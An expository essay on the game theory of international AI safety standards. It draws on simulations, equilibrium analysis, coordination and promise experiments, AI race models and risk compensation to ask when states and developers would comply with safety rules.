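LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 researchers who occasionally compare themselves with a colleague and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation did better when it cost less, when groups were smaller and when researchers saw more risk in failure. The effect of risk depends only on the probability of a loss multiplied by the share lost, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 10%. Both numbers are the researchers' perceptions, so a real danger has no effect if they don't believe in it.

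Cooperation didn't always succeed, even when following the guideline cost little. When it did, the population usually settled into a mixture of people who followed the guideline and people who didn't. LaCroix and Mohseni found the effect of group size perhaps the most surprising. A researcher in a group of one decides alone whether the guideline succeeds, but in a very large group one person's choice makes almost no difference, so anyone who ignores the guideline saves the cost and loses almost nothing.

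### Which states would comply?

Governments are more likely to work out their own interests than to copy a random neighbour. But the same payoffs can describe states if we look for Nash equilibria instead of simulating imitation. Suppose a standard succeeds if at least n states comply. What a state should do depends on how many others are complying:

- **Exactly n − 1 others.** The standard succeeds only if this state complies too. It gets b(1 − c) if it does and an average of b(1 − rm) if it doesn't, so it should comply when c is less than rm.
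- **n or more others.** The standard succeeds anyway, so the state gains cb by dropping out.
- **Fewer than n − 1 others.** The standard fails anyway, so complying would waste cb.

Take five states, three of which must comply, with r = 0.5, m = 0.8 and c = 0.1. If each state starts with 100, it loses 40 on average from failure and 10 from complying.

| States complying | Each complier gets | Each other state gets | Who would gain by switching? |
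|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | – | Any state, by dropping out (100) |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | Any complier, by dropping out (100) |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | Nobody |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | A complier by dropping out (60), or another state by joining (90) |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | The complier, by dropping out (60) |
| 0 | – | 60 | Nobody |

In equilibrium, either three states comply or none do. Universal compliance isn't an equilibrium, even though complying burdens each state only a quarter as much as failure would. Reducing that burden to c = 0.01 doesn't change this, because a fourth or fifth complier would still gain 1 by dropping out.

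If three compliers are enough, two free-riders do no harm. But there are ten possible sets of three, and every state would rather be one of the two free-riders, so they may all wait for each other to comply.

Coordination gets harder with more states. Suppose a state thinks that the others all have the same probability of complying and that they decide independently. If three of five states must comply, its own choice decides the outcome at most 37.5% of the time. Complying is then worth up to 15, which is more than the 10 it gives up by complying. If 12 of 20 states must comply, its choice decides the outcome at most 18% of the time, and complying is worth at most about 7. An equilibrium with exactly 12 compliers still exists, but the states would have to know which 12 will comply.

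As long as compliance has any net cost, universal adoption is an equilibrium only if the standard works only when every state complies. If all five had to comply in the example, each would get 90 by complying and 60 by dropping out. Universal non-compliance would still be an equilibrium, so trust would matter again. A state does better by complying if it sees more than a 25% chance that all four others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 71% likely to comply to reach that threshold, or about 93% likely with 20 states. Reducing c to 0.01 helps here, lowering the figure for five states from 71% to 40%.

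Alternatively, compliance could bring a private benefit that exceeds what a state gives up by complying. Suppose a state that complies also gains 12 from more reliable systems or better access to markets. It is then 2 better off complying, whatever the others do, and universal compliance is the only equilibrium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one way to create such a benefit. An international organisation would certify states that comply with international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China joined, other countries would have a strong reason to follow. It is less clear what would persuade the United States and China to join, since they least need other countries' AI products.

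### Why small groups may not help states

LaCroix and Mohseni extend their model to states, using UNESCO's plan for a recommendation on AI ethics as an example. UNESCO had 193 member states, and a state that ratified the recommendation would count as cooperating. They advise keeping the burden of cooperation low and starting with a few modest proposals. They also suggest letting each state fill in the details of a common framework, because small groups cooperate more easily.

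However, in their model a group that fails harms only itself, whereas the worst AI accidents might harm everyone. If they did, five careful states would still be in danger from a careless sixth, and dividing the world into smaller groups wouldn't make any state's compliance more decisive.

It would help if only a few states could cause the harm. This is probably true of the most advanced AI, which few countries can build. If an accident in any one of these countries could be catastrophic, the standard works only if they all comply, and universal compliance among them can be an equilibrium. Unfortunately, they also have the most to gain from getting ahead.

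A very powerful state might even act alone. Blomquist and colleagues discuss "privileged groups", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. A great power might enforce safety standards at home for its own sake, which would also benefit other countries. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still encourage each other to race.

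### When safety costs speed

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a state that ignores the guideline only saves the cost of following it. In a race, a state that skips precautions also gets ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race with two teams that must complete a certain number of development steps.

In each round, a Safe team pays a cost c and completes one step, while an Unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps. The teams share a market benefit, b, each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that is always Unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains. Unsafe teams may also be found out in any round and lose that round's benefit. Some teams start Safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

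In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything the teams earn along the way. If Unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

- **Setback risk below 33%.** Teams go Unsafe, and they earn more than they would if both were Safe.
- **Between 33% and 78%.** Both would earn more if both were Safe, but they go Unsafe anyway.
- **Above 78%.** Safe behaviour takes over.

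The cost of the precautions, c, doesn't affect either threshold. In a short race for a big prize, making safety cheaper doesn't help unless it also becomes faster.

The 78% threshold is the point above which teams that copy successful teams tend to become Safe. The threshold for a cooperative equilibrium is lower. Two Safe teams can each expect half the prize. If one switches to Unsafe, it wins the whole prize unless it has a setback. The payoffs are averages per round, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. Staying Safe is therefore the better choice if 1/2 is at least 1.5(1 − p), which means a setback risk of at least 67%. Han and colleagues' formulas for larger races give these figures:

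| Number of teams | Risk needed for mutual Safe to be an equilibrium | Risk needed for imitation to favour Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with more rivals has less to lose by cutting safety. With more teams, it is also more likely that at least one is Unsafe and will win. But once the risk passes 33%, they would all be better off Safe, however many teams there are.

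In a long race, the teams' regular earnings matter more than the distant prize, and cheap precautions help a lot. With two teams and no chance of being found out, teams that start Safe and then copy their rival do better than Unsafe teams once the setback risk exceeds c/b. If b is 4, reducing c from 1 to 0.5 lowers that threshold from 25% to 12.5%. Monitoring that gives a 50% chance of being found out in each round also lowers the threshold, from 25% to about 17% when c is 1. In a short race, losing one round's income hardly matters. A cheap standard is therefore much more promising if governments expect decades of ordinary competition than if they think a decisive prize is only a few years away.

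Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but they count only the developers' earnings. They include setbacks that harm the other teams, but this makes little difference in short races because a losing team has little left to lose. They don't consider harm to the public, so their advice is unsuitable for catastrophic risks. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models focus too much on winner-takes-all races when several advanced AI systems might coexist.

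There is some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a version of it in pairs. They had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Looking further, they found that players were more likely to go Unsafe after their rival had done so, and that those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. These weren't the tests they had planned, so the findings are tentative. If states behave similarly, the ones that are behind will be the hardest to keep to a standard, and one violation could lead to others. (When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play with up to five players,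 Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players. But some of the models couldn't keep track of the game, so this says little about states.)

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds commitments to the short race. Before the race starts, the two teams can commit to being Safe, but the commitment holds only if both agree. If a team commits and then goes Unsafe, its rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, can slow it down. In one example, the penalty reduces the offending team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the team that imposes it slows from 1 to 0.7.

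These commitments work well in the range where both teams would be better off playing Safe but normally play Unsafe. At a setback risk of 60%, they led to less Unsafe behaviour than punishment alone at most penalty strengths. But the commitments need penalties to work. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams made the commitment and broke it.

Some teams commit even though nobody punishes a team for refusing, because the teams willing to punish choose Safe only with rivals that have also committed. They choose Unsafe with anyone else, so a team that refuses has no careful rival to take advantage of.

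This would be hard to reproduce among many states. When teams race in pairs, each can be Safe with one rival and Unsafe with the next. But a state can't develop the same AI system carefully for the countries that signed an agreement and recklessly for those that didn't. If it speeds up in response to one non-signatory, it endangers all its partners too. States would also need a way to slow down a country that cheats. They could refuse to sell it advanced chips, but that wouldn't work against a country that makes its own.

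### Which precautions are really cheap?

Security is probably the easiest precaution to agree on. A state that lets a rival steal its best AI model loses its lead, so even a state determined to race wants good security. Defending against foreign intelligence services is expensive, but the state that pays for it gets much of the benefit.

Testing is also useful to whoever does it, because it finds faults before customers or soldiers do. A test may cost little, but acting on a bad result could mean months of delay, and nobody knows how long the delay will be until the results come in. A rule that requires states to test their systems is therefore much easier to accept than one that forbids them to release systems that fail.

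Reporting accidents takes little time, but most of the benefit goes to others, and a report may reveal a weakness to a rival. Each state would like to read everyone else's reports and file none of its own. One solution is to share reports only with states that contribute. The reports would then become what economists call a club good, which many can use at once but members can keep from outsiders. Blomquist and colleagues give academic journals as an example.

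Some safety research also makes AI more capable. States would gladly adopt the results, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that sharing such safety advances can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Delays and limits on training are different because they directly slow development. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei called for slower development again in September, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies supported him. Yet Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. According to an article from CFR, an American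 foreign policy think tank, Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a developer may treat the two kinds of precaution. In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable systems should give a strong argument that they aren't making a catastrophe significantly more likely. Some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took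 effect in July, still opens with recommendations for the industry. It also covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, which probably slow the company much less than a pause would.

States would face the same choice on a larger scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues don't expect the agreement to hold just because complying is easy.

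It may still make sense to begin with easy rules. LaCroix and Mohseni warn that combining many proposals can make all of them less likely to succeed, and suggest starting small and strengthening the rules later. But some rules are easy because they require very little, so high compliance may show only that a standard is shallow. Suppose a standards body reduces c from 0.1 to 0.02 by removing everything that might delay a release. If the remaining rules prevent an average loss of only 0.01, instead of 0.4, even a state whose compliance is decisive would do better to ignore them. States might still follow rules they find useful for their own reasons, but many would have done so without a standard.

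## Does announcing a common rule lead players to follow it?

Suppose rival states agree on a demanding safety standard with no penalty, certificate or trade rule attached. The standard doesn't change what each state gains or loses by choosing Safe or Fast, but every state has now read it and knows that the others have too. In a stag hunt, that might give each state enough confidence in the others to choose Safe.

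### Why a published rule might work

People are often good at guessing what others will guess. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Answers like these are focal points, options that players expect each other to choose, even without enforcement, because they stand out.

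People can also create focal points deliberately. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the example of a traffic light. Two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each gets 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. In his model, drivers who can't tell their roles apart end up going half the time, so both get 0 in half of their meetings. A light that is green for one driver and red for the other lets them coordinate every time without changing the payoffs.

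A safety standard might do the same for states in a stag hunt. "Run these tests before release" is specific enough for two governments to have the same thing in mind, but "be careful" can't be much of a focal point, since each state will have its own idea of what it means.

*When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of coordination experiments, describes a stag hunt by Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues in which two players got 8 each if both chose the cooperative option. A player who chose it alone got 1, and the other option always paid 5, so a player needed to be 57% sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. When the experimenters publicly recommended the cooperative option, which is close to announcing a common rule, players coordinated on it. Advice had less effect in a more complicated game, where each generation of players advised the next, and Devetag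 and Ortmann suspect that the complexity was the reason.

That is encouraging for standards, but players in this game had nothing to gain by pretending to follow the recommendation, which is an important difference from the AI race. A player who ignored it got 5 whatever the other player did.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that an agreement to play the better equilibrium can be worthless even when it is an equilibrium. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, sets out his example. With the options renamed, the payoffs are:

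| A player's own choice | Other chooses Safe | Other chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 0 |
| Fast | 8 | 7 |

In one version of the stag hunt, two players each choose Safe or Fast, and one of them promises beforehand to choose Safe. If she means it, she wants the other player to believe her, because she gets 9 if he chooses Safe and 0 if he doesn't. But if she intends to choose Fast, she still wants him to believe her, because she gets 8 if he chooses Safe and 7 if he doesn't. She would make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that the other player learns nothing from it.

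The objection is stronger for the AI race. In the two-state game where precautions are a small burden, misleading the rival is worth 5 points, not 1, so a state that plans to race has a strong incentive to sign and praise the standard.

Aumann's argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had earlier developed a theory with Reinhard Selten of how players choose between equilibria. Their theory gave priority to the equilibrium with a higher payoff for everyone. Harsanyi later replaced that rule with risk dominance, which in a simple game like this one selects the option that has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Here risk dominance selects Fast, which averages 7.5, compared with 4.5 for Safe.

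Other economists thought that promises would work anyway. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a promise self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the other player believed it, and self-signalling if the sender wants it believed only when it is true. An announcement in a dispute over whose technical standard to use has both properties, while a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither. Aumann's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

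Being self-committing may be enough to make a promise credible. A sender who expects the other player to believe her does best by choosing Safe, because Safe gives her 9 and Fast gives her 8, so she has no reason to lie. If he follows this reasoning, he has some grounds for believing her. But distrust is just as consistent. If she expects him to ignore the promise, she chooses Fast, and he is right to ignore it.

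Farrell also suggested that it matters when the sender makes up her mind. Someone who has already chosen Fast will still promise Safe because she loses nothing by doing so, but someone who promises before deciding may talk herself into keeping the promise. Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, reach a similar result with a formal model in which players believe messages whenever they can. Messages about intentions lead to the efficient outcome in Aumann's game, while messages about choices already made are useless. A government that signs a safety standard before settling its AI plans is stating an intention, whereas one that signs with a secret crash programme under way has already chosen. Rivals may not know which kind of government they are dealing with.

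### Promises between two players

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested messages in a stag hunt where each player got 1,000 if both chose Safe. A player who chose Safe alone got nothing, and a player who chose Fast got 800 whatever the other did. Players met a series of different partners. According to Charness, both players chose Safe in 0% of games without messages, 53% when one player could announce a choice and 90% when both could.

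Those figures come from the last 11 of 22 rounds. In the first 11, the rates were 10% without messages and 65% with one-way messages, so cooperation fell over time in both cases. One-way messages may have been less effective because the sender received no reply and still had to guess what her partner would do.

Since Fast always paid 800, players gained nothing by lying. Charness therefore ran Aumann's version with students in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates in economics, business or the humanities. They played ten rounds with anonymous partners drawn from groups of six. In each pair, one player marked on a slip of paper which option he or she intended to play, and the other read it before choosing. In another version, the sender chose first and wrote the message afterwards. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma as a check.

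| Game | Senders who promised Safe | All choices that were Safe | Safe choices after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 35% | – |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 47% | 52% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 11% |

A promise that Aumann considered empty raised cooperation from 35% to 91%. It worked equally well in three versions of the game, although the required confidence ranged from 67% to 88%. When senders chose their move before sending the message, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. These results also varied widely between groups, with nearly every promise followed by Fast in one group of six and every promise followed by Safe in another.

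In the prisoner's dilemma, the students promised to cooperate almost as often as in the stag hunt, but they usually broke their promises. So a dislike of breaking promises wasn't the only reason they worked in the stag hunt. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, states' signatures on a standard will predict compliance about as poorly as the students' written promises predicted cooperation.

Messages were much less effective in a similar experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton. Both players sent messages by computer before choosing. They announced Safe 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. After both had announced Safe, they chose it half the time, compared with 96% when the same researchers repeated the game of Cooper and colleagues. The two games differed only in the payoff for Fast. In the game of Cooper and colleagues it was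 always 800. In the other game it was 900 against a Safe partner and 700 against a Fast one, which gave players a reason to mislead each other.

Charness offers several possible reasons why his result differed from theirs, including that handwritten messages seem more sincere, that one-way messages are easier to interpret, and that students in Barcelona were more hopeful about each other. Nobody knows which is right. States adopting a common standard resemble the players in the less successful experiment, because both sides make announcements. They also have more to gain from misleading each other, relative to what they would get from mutual cooperation. In Barcelona, a player could gain 10 points by misleading a partner, compared with the 90 each got from mutual cooperation. In the other experiment, the gain was 200 compared with 1,000, and in the two-state game it is 5 compared with 9.5.

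### Larger groups

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known coordination failure in the laboratory, in which players exchanged no messages. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. As Crawford explains, each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while anyone else chose 1 got $0.10.

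Everyone choosing 7 was an equilibrium and plainly the best outcome for all. Yet within ten rounds, 72% of the students had cut their effort to 1. When fixed pairs played the same game, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Group size matters because one person can ruin the result, just as one state can undermine a standard that works only if every state complies. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, 7 is worth choosing only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to do so.

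Van Huyck and colleagues also tried making effort free. The students then had nothing to lose by choosing 7, and 96% of them chose it by the fifth round. But when the experimenters brought back the cost, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1.

This bears on the plan to begin with easy safety rules and strengthen them later, because players who cooperated when effort was free didn't keep cooperating once it had a cost again. Free effort in this experiment was also safer than free precautions would be in an AI race, where a state that takes them may still fall behind a rival that doesn't. Trust may build better in groups that start small. Devetag and Ortmann cite work by Roberto Weber in which groups learned to cooperate while small and then admitted new members who knew the group's history. Those groups could keep cooperating as they grew. A standard that starts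 with a few states and expands slowly might have a better chance than one that 190 countries sign at once.

Messages help groups too. When Blume and Ortmann let players in the effort game announce what they intended to do, groups quickly settled on the best outcome. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four playing a repeated game almost never cooperated without communication, but most cooperated fully once they could chat. The experimenters then reduced the chance of another round to one half, to see whether chat could sustain cooperation that wasn't a robust equilibrium. They concluded that communication works only if players also have clear incentives to cooperate.

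Devetag and Ortmann argue from experiments like these that coordination failure is the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, because real people can usually talk, watch each other and meet again. That seems right for many coordination problems. But a student who chose an effort of 1 got $0.70 whatever the others did, so she gained nothing by persuading them to work hard, whereas a state in an AI race that ignored a common standard would gain by persuading its rivals to follow it.

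### Pledges to avoid a disaster

Standards often set a line that no one should cross. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how well pledges work when players know where the line is and when they don't. They had 400 students play in groups of ten, without telling them that the game was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip a student bought gave each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

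Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. With a known target of 150, eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. When the students knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. About half the students in these two versions bought exactly 15 chips, an equal share of the target and the obvious focal point. Almost everyone (98%) bought at least as many as they had pledged. In each of the two failed groups, one person bought far fewer than promised, which was enough to cause the disaster.

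The results were very different when the target was a random number between 100 and 200 that nobody would know until the end. Students proposed more, about 166 chips per group on average, and pledged nearly 16 each, but they bought fewer than eight. Eighty-two percent broke their pledges, and no group escaped the disaster.

The payoffs explain most of this. If the other nine students have bought 135 chips towards a known target of 150, the last student can spend €6 on 15 chips and save herself €15. If the target could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, one extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from each extra chip, so the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

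A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the target was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the success rates. The middle column below follows from the payoffs.

| Target (chips) | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
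|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | up to €15 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where the extra chip was worth more than it cost. Pledges were equally easy to make in every version, and students kept them when doing so was in their own interest.

This is discouraging for AI because nobody knows how much testing, or how slow a pace, would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A standards body can set a threshold, and it may become a focal point, but a state that doubts whether it is the true threshold has the same reason to fall short as the students did. Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be seems to harm cooperation much less, so scientists might help more by working out which systems are dangerous than by refining estimates of the damage.

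Better information can also arrive too late. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round version in groups of six, in which the target could at first be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. They then cooperated more and appeared to avoid disaster more often, but the latter improvement wasn't statistically reliable. A less precise range, $84 to $156, didn't have this effect.

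### A race without a common rule

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published the experiment that most closely resembles an AI race. The 338 people in the main analysis, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland, played online as companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe, and Unsafe was again 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Players got 2 points each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front then won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level.

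A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback, and one player's Unsafe choices could not cause a setback for the other.

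Neither hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance held up. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that people weren't behaving as expected.

| Maximum risk | Average points if both are always Safe | Average points if both are always Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
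|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The points are calculated from the rules of the game, and the last column excludes the first round. At a maximum risk of 90%, two reckless players could expect about a ninth as many points as two careful ones, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Part of the reason may be that one Unsafe choice could be enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, it won the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for an average of 99 points. If both players think this way, each has a reason not to stay Safe.

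The researchers found two patterns in unplanned analyses, and the better supported one is that players tend to choose Unsafe after a rival has done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival had chosen it. But in a regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect is less than half as large as in comparable regressions and just misses statistical significance. The researchers also warn that these results don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

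The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pattern is clearest when both players played Safe in the previous round, and even then it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just played Unsafe, it disappears or reverses.

If players do copy each other, a standard might help by getting both sides to choose Safe in the first round, since people who chose Unsafe then tended to choose it more often later. The experiment didn't test this, because the players had no common rule and couldn't make promises or agreements. A follow-up experiment could show some pairs a published safety rule before the race and compare their choices with those of the other pairs, preferably in a version where one player's accident also harms the other.

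### From students to governments

Role-playing games use people who know more about AI and give them more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run between 2020 and 2024. It reports that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but agreements were hard to reach and trust was hard to maintain. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

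This is weaker evidence than the experiments, even though the setting is closer to real life. The three lead facilitators reported what they remembered and thought important, and did not compare games that had a common rule with games that didn't. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may affect how it unfolds and what its organisers notice. Still, the deception is what one would expect from Aumann's argument.

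Experiments with students are useful for refuting sweeping claims. Groups of 15 playing for a few dollars failed to reach the outcome they all preferred, which counts against the claim that rational players will always find it. The Barcelona results count against the claim that nonbinding promises never carry information. But we can't use these experiments to estimate how often governments would keep their promises. The percentages change a great deal with small changes in the game, and Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers have paid little attention to how well their results apply outside the lab.

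Governments differ from students in ways that could push the results in either direction. They have reputations to protect, deal with the same rivals for decades, and can talk through diplomats and crisis channels instead of ticking a box. They also employ professionals to deceive other governments, and the stakes are much higher than the £5 bonus in the AI race experiment. A president who wants to keep a promise may be unable to because a ministry, a company or the next president won't go along with it. In EfD's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, Dannenberg concedes that climate negotiations are more complex than her game but says the basic incentive problem is the same. For AI too, it is probably best to use these experiments to learn which incentives make promises fail, without taking the failure rates literally.

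Two simplifications probably make the laboratory results too optimistic. Players in most of these games could read every payoff from a printed table, but no government has such a table for advanced AI. The players also found out soon after choosing whether cooperation had failed, from an announcement or their own earnings, whereas rival states might have to wait years.

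## Can sharing safety methods lead rivals to take more risk?

Publishing a safety method, unlike promising to be careful, might make carelessness less dangerous. In the two-state game where precautions reduce payoffs only slightly, each state gets 9.5 if both play Safe, while a state that plays Fast against a Safe rival gets only 9, partly because its own system could cause an accident. If a shared method lowered that risk enough to raise the 9 to 10, each state would gain by switching to Fast, and mutual Safe would no longer be an equilibrium.

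Sharing safety methods could lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Similarly, even if every state adopts the best practices for AI, they may all use the extra safety to develop it faster.

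### When safety buys speed

Suppose a state's chance of causing a disaster is the hazard per unit of speed multiplied by its speed. At a hazard of 0.10 and a speed of 2, the risk is 20%. A new method halves the hazard to 0.05. If the state keeps the same speed, the risk falls to 10%, but if it speeds up to 5, the risk rises to 25%. The method raises the risk only if the state more than doubles its speed, to above 4.

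*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a model of a single AI developer to show why anyone might respond so strongly. A simplified version fits the example. Suppose a disaster is worth 0, standing still is worth 6, and each unit of speed adds 1 if there is no disaster. At hazard h and speed s, the average payoff is (1 − hs)(6 + s), which is highest when s = 1/(2h) − 3. The best speed is therefore 2 at the old hazard and 7 at the new one. If nobody can go faster than 5, the state goes at 5 under the new hazard.

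| Hazard per unit of speed | Speed the state chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.0625 | 5 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 10% |

When the technology is very dangerous, the state does not pursue it. If it becomes somewhat safer, the state starts, and the risk rises until the state reaches top speed. After that, the state cannot go any faster, so further safety improvements reduce the risk. If the hazard starts at 0.10, a method has to cut it by more than 60% to leave the world safer than before. Aviation probably went through both stages. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now, but later improvements made each flight much safer.

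The response is this large only if the state has a lot to lose and fear of disaster is holding it well below its top speed. The example values standing still at 6 to give the state a lot to lose. If that value were 0 and there were no top speed, the state would keep the risk at 50% whatever the hazard.

A state chooses its speed based on the hazard it believes it faces. If it thinks a method halves the hazard when the method does nothing, it goes at speed 5 and the real risk is 50%. A standard that overstates how much safety it provides could therefore be worse than no standard.

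### Adding a rival

Competition gives each side another reason to turn safety into speed. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance trade-off model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Competitors choose how powerful to make a risky technology, and more powerful versions are less safe. A safety breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, but it also lets competitors take on riskier systems to beat their rivals. The result depends on where they start:

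- **Already at the limit of performance.** If going further would be prohibitively expensive, competitors can't use the breakthrough to gain performance, so the risk falls.
- **Held back by concern for safety.** Competitors use some of the extra safety to gain performance, which can cancel the whole benefit. Only a breakthrough large enough to push them to the limit is sure to reduce the risk.

Total risk can rise, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the possibility more weight, but expects compensation to be only partial in most cases.

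Most of the evidence suggests that extra risk-taking offsets only part of a safety gain. Many studies since Peltzman's have found little or no such effect among ordinary drivers, although drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer. The evidence for the effect is especially strong in NASCAR, where going slightly faster can win the race, and which is probably a better comparison for AI than ordinary driving. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that technology races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a bigger difference to who wins.

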